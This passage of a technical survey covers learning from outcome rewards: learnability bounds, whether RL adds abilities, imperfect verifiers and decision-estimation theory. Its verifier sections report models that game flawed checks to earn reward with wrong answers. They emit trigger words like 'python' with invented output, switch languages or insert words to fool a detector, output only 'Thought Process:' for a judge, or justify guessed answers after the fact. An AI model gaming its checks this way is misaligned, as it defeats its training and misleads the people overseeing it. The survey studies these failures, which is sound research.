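| Only 15 | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems worked far better than training on the test difficulty. This advantage remained when the variety of difficulties, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training were held fixed. An accuracy of 52.9% is far from the complete standstill in the theorem, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its exponential size. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

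*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* describes more generally when outcomes favour the right steps. In this paper, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) assume that a model already has a set of skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step. For step $h$ and skill $j$, they define the task-advantage ratio

$$\rho_{h,j} = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{pass} \mid \text{skill } j \text{ at step } h)}{\mathbb{P}(\text{pass} \mid \text{another skill at step } h)}.$$

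They derive an exact formula for the average update when the model trains on its successes. In a slightly rearranged form, the update to a skill's score is proportional to

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{skill } j \text{ at step } h \mid \text{pass}) - \mathbb{P}(\text{skill } j \text{ at step } h).$$

This is positive exactly when $\rho_{h,j} > 1$. Training therefore reinforces whatever is more common among successes than among all attempts, whether or not it is right.

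Two of their examples show how this can go wrong. In one, the model must find out which of $d$ bits, each 1 or −1, to multiply together. Any wrong selection still gives the right product half the time. For a model that selects at random, $\rho$ for the right choice at each step is only $1 + 1/2^{d-1}$. With 20 bits, the model passes half the time, but the right choice raises its chance of passing by a factor of only 1.000002.

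In the other example, the model writes 1 or 2 at each of two steps. Writing 1 twice always passes, writing 2 twice passes for half of the prompts, and writing one of each never passes. If the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, its chance of passing is $p$ after a 1 and $(1-p)/2$ after a 2, so writing 1 is the better choice only if $p > 1/3$. A base policy just above this threshold ends up passing every time, while one just below it learns to write 2 and levels off at 50%. The success rate rises during training in both cases, so a rise doesn't show that the model is learning the right steps.

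Barzilai and colleagues prove that when every right skill has $\rho \ge 1 + a$ throughout training and every wrong one has $\rho < 1$, the model learns the whole composition in a number of updates that grows with $H^2$. This count can be misleading because the model redraws each answer until one passes, and the count leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose the base policy picks the right skill half of the time at each of 50 steps, and each wrong choice halves the chance of passing. Then $\rho = 2$ at every step, a large advantage. But a random attempt passes with probability $0.75^{50}$, so at the start each success takes about 1.8 million attempts on average. A learner needs both a success rate that isn't too low and successes that favour the right steps.

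*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar limit for transformers that start with only one-step skills. With policy gradient, they provably learn to combine these skills up to a constant number of steps, beyond which the gradient is nearly zero.

### Does outcome training add abilities?

If learning depends so much on the base policy, outcome training might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do. Researchers call this sharpening and usually test for it with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem with success rate $p$ is solved at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

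Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with outcome rewards, on problems in mathematics, programming and image understanding. The trained models were better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$.

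Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the models' correct solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems they had solved. The base model answered 25 of these correctly, with at least one valid derivation for 24. The trained model also answered 25 correctly, with at least one valid derivation for 23. The programming problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit those of the trained model, and that learning from a stronger model's solutions can take a model beyond that limit.

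But a crossing of the two curves doesn't prove that training added nothing. Suppose a base model has success rates of 10% and 1% on two problems, and training changes these to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%, entirely because of the second problem. Average pass@256 could still fall if we added a third problem that only the trained model could solve.

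Later papers therefore count gains and losses separately. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved only 5.4%. Chance contributes to both figures, since a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem fails in all 256 attempts 46% of the time. Two batches of answers from the same model would also show some gains and losses of about equal size, so the fair comparison is with a second batch from the base model.

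*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. It proposes protecting these problems during training, and most of the benefit comes from the model continuing to solve them.

The losses are not universal either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly every problem. Yet the share of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell by over 40%, which would be an expansion by the standard of Yue and colleagues. Bangera and Gupta's stronger evidence for sharpening is that simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity detected planted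 reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 stages.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several model families. The method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trains it on outcomes. This result is consistent with the base model barrier because the teacher supplies information that outcomes don't contain.

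Part of the disagreement is about how high a success rate must be to count as an ability. A base policy that solves a problem at a rate of 1 in 1,000 will usually have no success in 256 attempts, so solving the problem after training looks like a new ability. In the theory, the base policy can already solve this problem, since a few thousand attempts would produce several successes. No practical number of attempts $k$ can distinguish a success rate of $10^{-6}$ from zero.

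Sharpening a model on some problems can also help it solve others that it almost never solved before. A model that gets each step right half of the time solves one in eight three-step problems, so it can easily learn from outcome rewards on those. If training raised its success rate per step to 99% and the improvement carried over, its chance of solving a 50-step problem would rise from about $10^{-15}$ to 61%. The worst-case lower bounds don't exclude this, because they allow for prompts on which practice with other prompts doesn't help. The equation-solving model that Ran-Milo and colleagues trained only on problems up to complexity 10 shows that such transfer can happen.

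*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations on data structures with training on sequences of them. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences. Training on sequences greatly improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations.

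## When the outcome check is wrong

Most of the theorems so far assume that labels, however noisy, average to the quantity the learner should maximise. But real checks also make errors that don't average out. A checker that compares final answers may reject 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2, and software tests may accept a program that fails on untested inputs.

### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. A share FP of wrong answers pass the check (false positives), and a share FN of right answers fail it (false negatives). If a policy is right with probability $p$, its pass rate is

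$$p\,(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FP} = \mathrm{FP} + (1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})\,p.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula under the stated assumption that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on anything else about the prompt or answer.

Under this assumption, the pass rate is a linear function of the true success rate, with slope $1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$ (Youden's index). When FP + FN is below 1, the slope is positive, so the better policy has the higher pass rate. When the sum is exactly 1, the check gives no information, and when it is above 1, the better policy has the lower pass rate.

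The slope also determines how much data the learner needs. If the true success rates of two policies differ by $\delta$, their pass rates differ by only $(1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})\,\delta$. The number of episodes needed to detect a difference grows with its inverse square, so the errors multiply it by about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})^2}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves an upper bound with the same factor for a version of the standard Q-learning algorithm that receives step rewards with known error rates.

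Real checks can require only modestly more episodes than a perfect check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, the rule-based checker would require about 1.25 times as many episodes as a perfect check, and the judge about four times as many.

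Given both error rates, a learner can replace the label $Y$ with $(Y-\mathrm{FP})/(1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN})$, whose expected value is the true label. The earlier theorems then apply, with a noisier label. But ranking policies doesn't require the correction, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number preserves their order. Applying the correction to the rewards in GRPO has no effect, because GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalisation.

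### Errors that depend on the policy

Now let the error rate differ between two policies. No right answers fail in this example.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80% | 70% |
| Share of wrong answers that pass | 2% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 80.4% | 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 85% |

Policy A is better, but B has the higher pass rate, so collecting more data makes it more likely that B is wrongly chosen. B's observed pass rate is higher about 80% of the time with 100 episodes from each policy, 99.7% of the time with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000.

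By the first section's definition, this problem isn't learnable. The check would produce the same data in another environment where all of B's passing answers are right and B really is the better policy.

This bias is a different problem from credit assignment, which enough varied episodes can solve if the totals are correct. Here the total is wrong, and splitting it into step rewards would only spread the error over the steps. The learner needs information from outside the check, such as a careful review of some passing answers. Of the answers that pass, 99.5% of policy A's are right, compared with 82% of policy B's. A reviewer who carefully examined 50 passing answers from each would find about nine wrong ones from B and probably none from A.

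Testing the check before training may not reveal the problem. Suppose a model initially behaves like A on 99% of its attempts and like B on 1%. Only 2.7% of its wrong answers pass, so the check looks very good. But training on the pass rate makes B's behaviour more common, and the share of wrong answers that pass rises towards 50%.

### How much random error training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with constant error rates. If $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the label at success rate $p$, the average update changes $p$ at a speed proportional to

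$$\frac{1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}}{\sigma(p)}\; p^2(1-p)^2$$

in the simplest case of one right and one wrong kind of answer. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is the one from the previous section for the simplest policy gradient. The sign of Youden's index decides whether the model improves or gets worse. Rad and colleagues estimate that an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates. The data factor above would be four, but their formula describes average updates and leaves out sampling noise.

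They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python programming problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| FP | FN | 1 − FP − FN | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
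| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, but the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues show that if training includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the final accuracy depends on the noise, so further training would not close the gap.

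At the same index of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, possibly because they make the average update smaller. The formula divides the update by the label's standard deviation, which at a success rate of 12.8% is 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so the average update is 2.3 times as large with the false negatives.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect single answers or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. When they flipped all results in a group together, average validation scores stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. With only a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At a noise rate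 of 10%, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-answer flips, compared with 0.900 without noise.

The normalisation in GRPO helps explain this. If all eight answers in a group are right, flipping every result leaves eight equal scores and causes no update. Flipping one result leaves seven passes and one failure, which gives that right answer a normalised score of −2.6. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

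### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the errors are systematic, because every right answer fails and one particular wrong answer always passes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang (2026), disputes earlier reports that models learn well even from completely wrong keys. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were right. After removing these, Zhu and Kang found that training only on wrong keys gave accuracy on mathematics benchmarks 8 to 10 percentage points lower than training on clean data. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Algorithms designed to correct for noise did not help.

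Small shares of wrong keys do much less harm. In the same study, making 10% of the keys wrong lowered the score by 1.5 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the keys were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, but Llama models got worse starting at 50%.

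Outcome rewards can still favor a correct method when most answer keys are wrong. If 70% of keys are wrong, a method that always gives the right answer still passes on 30% of the questions. A faulty method passes more often only if its mistakes match the wrong keys on more than 30% of the questions. When the wrong keys come from many unrelated mistakes, there may be no single faulty method that matches that many.

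Errors can be common in real datasets. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 62% of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

Some of the apparent robustness may be specific to Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 46 training studies, 44 of which used Qwen models. They report that entirely random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. If a model improves even with random rewards, its improvement with noisy rewards is weak evidence that training can extract information from them.

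### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the answer, and random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific errors into the check. The percentages in the table are the final accuracies Gupta and Joshi report. Training with a perfect check led to 85.6% accuracy.

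| Error in the check | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random flips of 20% or 50% of the verdicts on right or on wrong answers | Slower learning, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Right answers in English fail | A long delay, then learning |
| Wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth pass | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
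| Any answer containing "python" passes | Accuracy collapses to 0.6% |

Even rejecting English answers did not make training fail, because the models could avoid the rejection. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repeated words that caused errors in the language detector. False positives are more dangerous than false negatives because the model can earn the reward with wrong answers.

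The two trigger words had different effects because they appear in different kinds of answers. Models that wrote "Certainly" mostly continued with a normal calculation, while those that wrote "python" wrote program code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's effect depended mainly on how often it occurred before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

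The check's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. A check that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true answer accepted fewer of them than a check that did so on both sides, but training went worse, presumably because the one-sided check pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating. Using a perfect check at every tenth step mostly fixed the cases where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing a collapse took a perfect check at every second step.

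Real checks show similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers beginning with certain phrases. After training against this judge, the model produced only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. But systematic false positives are not always harmful. In another study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The false positives did not become more common during 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

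### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Whether an answer is a false positive depends on the goal. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a model that solved a Sokoban puzzle, which requires pushing boxes onto targets, even though its written plans were incoherent. The reward was correct if the goal was only to solve the puzzle, but it was a false positive if the goal was to write a plan that a person can follow.

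The reasoning can matter even to someone who only wants right answers, because the model will later face other questions. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answered a question about two pairs of magnets correctly even though it mistook two south poles facing each other for a pair that attracts. The same misreading could easily lead to a wrong answer about another picture, so the outcome on a training question is only a proxy for success on new ones.

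If the goal is valid reasoning, an answer check is itself a noisy check of the reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$ and flawed reasoning with probability $b$. Then $\mathrm{FN} = 1-a$ and $\mathrm{FP} = b$, so Youden's index is

$$1 - (1-a) - b = a - b.$$

With $a = 95\%$ and $b = 30\%$, the difference $a - b$ is 0.65, so rewarding answers also favours valid reasoning. This fits the thesis of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025).

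But $b$ is an average over many kinds of flawed reasoning, and training can select the kind that passes most often. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a model that recalls or guesses the answer, then writes a plausible justification. If this produces the correct answer 98% of the time, an answer check rewards it more often than valid reasoning that does so 95% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that answer rewards encourage models to guess an answer and test it instead of deriving it, but does not test this with a training experiment.

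In the experiments of *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that also judged the reasoning disagreed with the answer check on 10–15% of solutions. In some of these cases, the answer was right but the teacher rejected the reasoning, though the teacher can also be wrong.

### When step checks make errors of their own

If the method matters, the steps can be checked too, but a long solution gives a step checker many chances to be wrong. Suppose the checker accepts valid steps 98% of the time and flawed steps 20% of the time, independently for each step, and a solution passes only if every step is accepted. Then only 36% of fully valid 50-step solutions pass, along with about 7% of those with one flawed step. The difference between these rates, Youden's index, is 0.29, so comparing policies by this verdict takes about 12 times as many episodes as with a perfect check.

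*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how such errors build up when a step checker guides a model's writing. It covers sampling answers from a trained model, not training. The checker estimates the base policy's value at each partial answer. If these estimates are exact, the model can sample one token at a time, with probability proportional to the token's usual probability times the value after it.

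Small errors can spoil this method. In one example, the task is to write a random string of the letters a and b, and the checker overestimates the value by 10% whenever the last letter is a. The sampler then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In 10,000 letters, this adds up to about 240 extra a's, nearly five standard deviations above the expected number. In another example, the checker's estimates lag by one step. They are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they contain no information about the next token, so the sampler chooses as if it had no checker.

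The remedy of Rohatgi and colleagues is an algorithm called VGB, which can also delete the last token. It moves forward with the weights just described, and backward with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current partial answer. With these weights, moves in both directions along the same link balance in the long run. A complete answer $y$ has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to

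$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y) \times (\text{score of } y \text{ from the outcome check}).$$

Errors in the step checker don't appear in this expression because they affect how long the walk takes, but not which complete answers it favours. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the walk produces a complete answer in on the order of $H^3$ moves, up to logarithmic factors, while drawing whole answers until one passes can take on the order of $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ attempts, which may be exponential in $H$.

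This guarantee requires an exact outcome check. Without one, VGB still limits how far step errors build up, but it can't converge to the right distribution. An imperfect step checker is therefore most useful for guiding the search when the final result must still pass a reliable check.

A step checker's errors matter more when a model trains against it, because the model can adapt to them. Gupta and Joshi report that for one model trained this way, rephrasing its solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward, so wording accounted for much of the gain. In the VeriGate experiments, using a step checker's score as the outcome reward lowered a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 71% to 31%. This drop did not occur when training used the checker only on problems where every attempt had failed the answer check.

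## Can one measure of difficulty cover every case?

So far, the difficulty of learning from outcomes has depended on the noise in the label, the coverage of the data, the aggregation rule or the success rate of the base policy. A general theory would replace these with one quantity that is small exactly when a learner can succeed. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) requires such a theory to provide a lower bound on the regret of every learner and an algorithm whose regret nearly matches that bound.

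The most developed candidate is the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. The chain calculations below are simple additions to their theory.

### A price on information

The learner starts with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible environments, one of which is the real one. For an environment $M$, let $J_M(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$, let $\pi_M$ be the best policy, and let $M(\pi)$ be the distribution of everything the learner observes when it runs $\pi$ for one episode. The learner also has a current guess $\bar M$ about the environment. With total rewards in $[0,1]$, the DEC is

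$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal{M},\bar M) = \min_{p}\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[\underbrace{J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\pi)}_{\text{regret}} \;-\; \gamma\,\underbrace{D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)}_{\text{information}}\Big].$$

The information term is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions,

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_x \big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2 = 2 - 2\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}.$$

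It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no observation in common. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/D^2$ samples.

The formula describes a game. The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then chooses the environment where $p$ does worst. The opponent's payoff is the learner's regret minus $\gamma$ times the amount of evidence against the guess $\bar M$. When the DEC is small, the learner can choose its policies so that any large regret comes with a lot of evidence.

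This leads directly to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions. Before each episode, it estimates the environment from past data, uses the estimate as $\bar M$, solves the game for $p$ and runs a policy drawn from $p$. If $D_t^2$ is the expected information in episode $t$, adding and subtracting $\gamma D_t^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(n) = \sum_{t=1}^n\big(\text{regret}_t - \gamma D_t^2\big) + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^n D_t^2 \;\lesssim\; n\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma + \gamma\log|\mathcal{M}|,$$

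where $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is the value for the worst guess. The second term is bounded because a good estimator's squared errors add up to at most about $\log|\mathcal{M}|$, however many episodes there are.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a regret much below

$$\max_\gamma\,\min\{n\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma,\;\gamma\}.$$

This is a simplified form. The theorem restricts the DEC to environments whose best value is not much higher than the guess's, and it leaves out logarithmic factors.

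### Why less feedback never helps

The kind of feedback affects only $M(\pi)$, the distribution of what the learner observes. A policy's regret depends only on the policy and the environment, so it is the same whether the learner gets $H$ step rewards, their total or a noisy label.

Replacing step rewards with their total merges observations that differ only in how the total was divided among the steps. Suppose two such observations have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ in one environment and $q_1$ and $q_2$ in another. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

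$$\sqrt{(p_1+p_2)(q_1+q_2)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{p_1q_1}+\sqrt{p_2q_2}.$$

Merging therefore can't increase $D^2$, by the data-processing inequality. The learner gets no more information and its regret stays the same, so the bracket in the DEC can't shrink for any $p$ or $M$, and so the DEC with totals is at least as large as the DEC with step rewards. Adding noise to the total has the same effect.

This conclusion doesn't require the DEC, because a learner with step rewards could always use only their sum. The DEC is useful because it measures how much information the learner loses. In the three-step chain with $\Delta = 0.2$, suppose each step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 after a right action and 0.4 after a wrong one. The learner plays 1, 0, 1 and must determine whether the hidden string is $(1,0,1)$ or $(0,0,1)$.

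| Observed feedback | $D^2$ | $1/D^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.040 | 25 |
| Their sum | 0.014 | 71 |
| A label of 0 or 3 with the same average | 0.0045 | 221 |

The last column grows in the ratio 1 : 2.9 : 8.9, close to $1 : H : H^2$ for $H=3$. The same factors separated the three kinds of feedback in the section on recovering step rewards.

The same argument applies when the learner can no longer observe the trajectory, the case that Zhuo and colleagues studied. Foster, Kakade and colleagues also note that tabular learning would then take exponentially many episodes.

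The original framework must be extended to handle preferences, because it assumes that the learner observes a reward whose average is the policy's value. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Chen, Mei and Bai, 2022) defines versions of the DEC for several learning goals and kinds of feedback, including preferences. The paper's general upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about $\log|\mathcal{M}|/\varepsilon$, which is about 1,400 for a million environments and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

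The Hellinger distance also measures how much more informative a comparison can be than a verdict on one trajectory alone. If a trajectory's total is either 50 or 49, a yes-or-no verdict from the sigmoid model separates the two possibilities by $D^2 \approx 8\times10^{-23}$, while a comparison with a trajectory whose total is 49 separates them by $D^2 \approx 0.06$.

### Two exponential failures with the same cause

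On the all-success chain, each hidden string $\theta$ is one environment, and a policy has value 1 if it plays $\theta$ and 0 if it plays any other sequence. Let the guess $\bar M$ be an equal mixture of all $2^H$ environments, so every sequence passes with probability $2^{-H}$.

With outcome labels, a wrong sequence fails for certain in the real environment and almost for certain under the guess, so $D^2$ is only about $2^{-H}$. The right sequence gives $D^2 \approx 2$, but averaged over all possible strings, the learner plays it with probability only $2^{-H}$. The average information is therefore about $3\cdot2^{-H}$, while the average regret is $1-2^{-H}$. The worst environment is at least as bad for the learner as the average one, so approximately

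$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1+3\gamma}{2^H}.$$

For $H=20$ and $\gamma=1{,}000$, this is 0.997. The DEC stays large until $\gamma$ is of order $2^H$, so the lower bound implies that a learner needs about $2^H$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

With step rewards, each string produces a different pattern of rights and wrongs, whatever sequence the learner plays. If the guess gives string $\theta$ the weight $\nu(\theta)$, then $D^2 = 2\big(1-\sqrt{\nu(\theta)}\big)$. A learner that plays each string with probability $\nu(\theta)$ makes the bracket equal to

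$$1-\nu(\theta) - 2\gamma\big(1-\sqrt{\nu(\theta)}\big) = \big(1-\sqrt{\nu(\theta)}\big)\big(1+\sqrt{\nu(\theta)}-2\gamma\big).$$

This is never positive once $\gamma\ge1$. The DEC thus captures the whole gap between one episode and $2^H$.

Nearly the same calculation applies to the two-step problem of Chen and colleagues, although its outcome is an ordinary sum and its difficulty comes from two rewards that cancel. Here $N$ vectors replace the $2^H$ sequences, and finding the target gains 1/9 instead of 1. With exact totals, the DEC is at least about $1/9 - 3\gamma/N$. For $d=100$, $N$ can be about 640 million, so the DEC stays above half its initial value until $\gamma$ reaches about 12 million. When the learner sees only totals, the problem reduces to the ReLU bandit, for which Foster, Kakade and colleagues also obtain a lower bound exponential in $d$.

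The success rate of a base policy fits the same pattern. Suppose a prompt has exactly one right answer, and the learner knows only that the base policy writes it with probability at least $\alpha$. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most $1/\alpha$ answers can be that likely. In the worst case, the learner has to try a constant fraction of them, which takes on the order of $1/\alpha$ attempts.

### What the upper and lower bounds leave open

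The upper bound contains $\log|\mathcal{M}|$, which comes from estimating the environment, and the lower bound does not. The bounds can still separate polynomial from exponential difficulty as long as $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ is polynomial. On the chain, $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ is only about $0.69H$. But many of the theorems about outcome labels differ by a factor of $H$, so the gap matters when comparing them.

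The DEC's upper and lower bounds on regret do not match for the ordinary chain with labels of 0 or $H$. This chain is a linear bandit in $H$ dimensions, so its DEC is of order $H/\gamma$ when totals are in $[0,1]$. The upper bound is then of order $H\sqrt n$, while the lower bound is only of order $\sqrt{Hn}$. For step rewards in $[0,1]$, these correspond to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ and $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Ren and Xie's specialised proof shows that $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is correct.

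The upper bound doesn't always give the true rate. In a bandit with $A$ unrelated actions, a refined upper bound is $\sqrt{An\log A}$, but the true rate is $\sqrt{An}$, which matches the lower bound. Foster, Kakade and colleagues conclude that capturing the difficulty of estimation correctly requires complexity measures besides the DEC.

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, close the other main gaps. They replace the price on information with a limit. For a learner that only has to output a good policy at the end, their version is

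$$\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\rho(\mathcal{M},\bar M) = \min_{p,q}\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\big[J_M(\pi_M)-J_M(\pi)\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\big[D^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big]\le\rho^2\Big\}.$$

The learner explores with $q$ and outputs a policy from $p$. After $n$ episodes it can't rule out environments within a squared distance of about $1/n$ from the guess, and the formula gives its loss in the worst of these. The lower bound on the final loss uses $\rho^2\approx1/n$, and the upper bound uses $\rho^2\approx\log|\mathcal{M}|/n$. Both hold up to logarithmic factors and take the worst case over guesses, including mixtures of environments. A mixture need not be a possible environment. In the all-success calculation, for instance, every sequence passes with probability $2^{-H}$ under the mixture, but no real environment has this property. The earlier lower bound didn't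 allow mixtures as guesses, but Foster, Golowich and Han prove that the right answer requires them.

This version also suggests a way to treat offline data, which the theory of interactive learning doesn't cover. The method is to fix $q$ at the data collector's policy. If the collector always repeats the step 1 action at step 2, the distance between the strings $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ is zero, so any output policy loses at least 0.2 in one of the two environments, however large $n$ is.

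Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove that a class is learnable, meaning that regret of order $n^p$ with $p<1$ is possible, exactly when its DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of $1/\gamma$, provided the estimation error grows slowly enough. This result applies as $n$ grows with the class held fixed. An all-success chain with 20 steps meets the condition, even though its DEC shrinks only once $\gamma$ exceeds about a million. The researchers call learnability a coarse property and regard it as a sanity check.

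Using the DEC on a real task is harder still, because it is defined for a class of environments rather than a single task, and its value depends heavily on the class. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the real environment, there is nothing to learn, and the DEC is zero for the correct guess. If every prompt can have any answer, independently of the others, the learner learns nothing about one prompt by practicing on another. A realistic class for proof-writing would lie between these extremes, but nobody knows how to write it down, let alone compute $M(\pi)$ for each member.

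The class must also include the transitions. Foster, Kakade and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bounds are generally tight only for learners that model the transitions explicitly. The coverability theorem of Chen and colleagues avoids this requirement by using classes of Q-functions and rewards instead. Even with a suitable class, Estimation-to-Decisions must solve the game before every episode. On a 20-step all-success chain, that game has about a million action sequences on one side and about a million environments on the other.

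### How many bits are in a label?

A simpler idea is to measure difficulty by counting bits of information. People often remark that a pass-or-fail label contains at most one bit, so a learner with much to learn needs many episodes.

The limit is easy to prove for the chain, where trajectories contain no information about the hidden string. Consider a learner that makes no random choices. Its output depends only on the labels, and $n$ pass-or-fail labels can come out in at most $2^n$ ways, so it has at most $2^n$ possible outputs. If there are $N$ equally likely strings and each requires a different output, the learner is right with probability at most $2^n/N$. Random choices don't help, because a randomised learner is an average over learners without randomness. To be right at least half of the time, the learner needs

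$$n \;\ge\; \log_2 N - 1.$$

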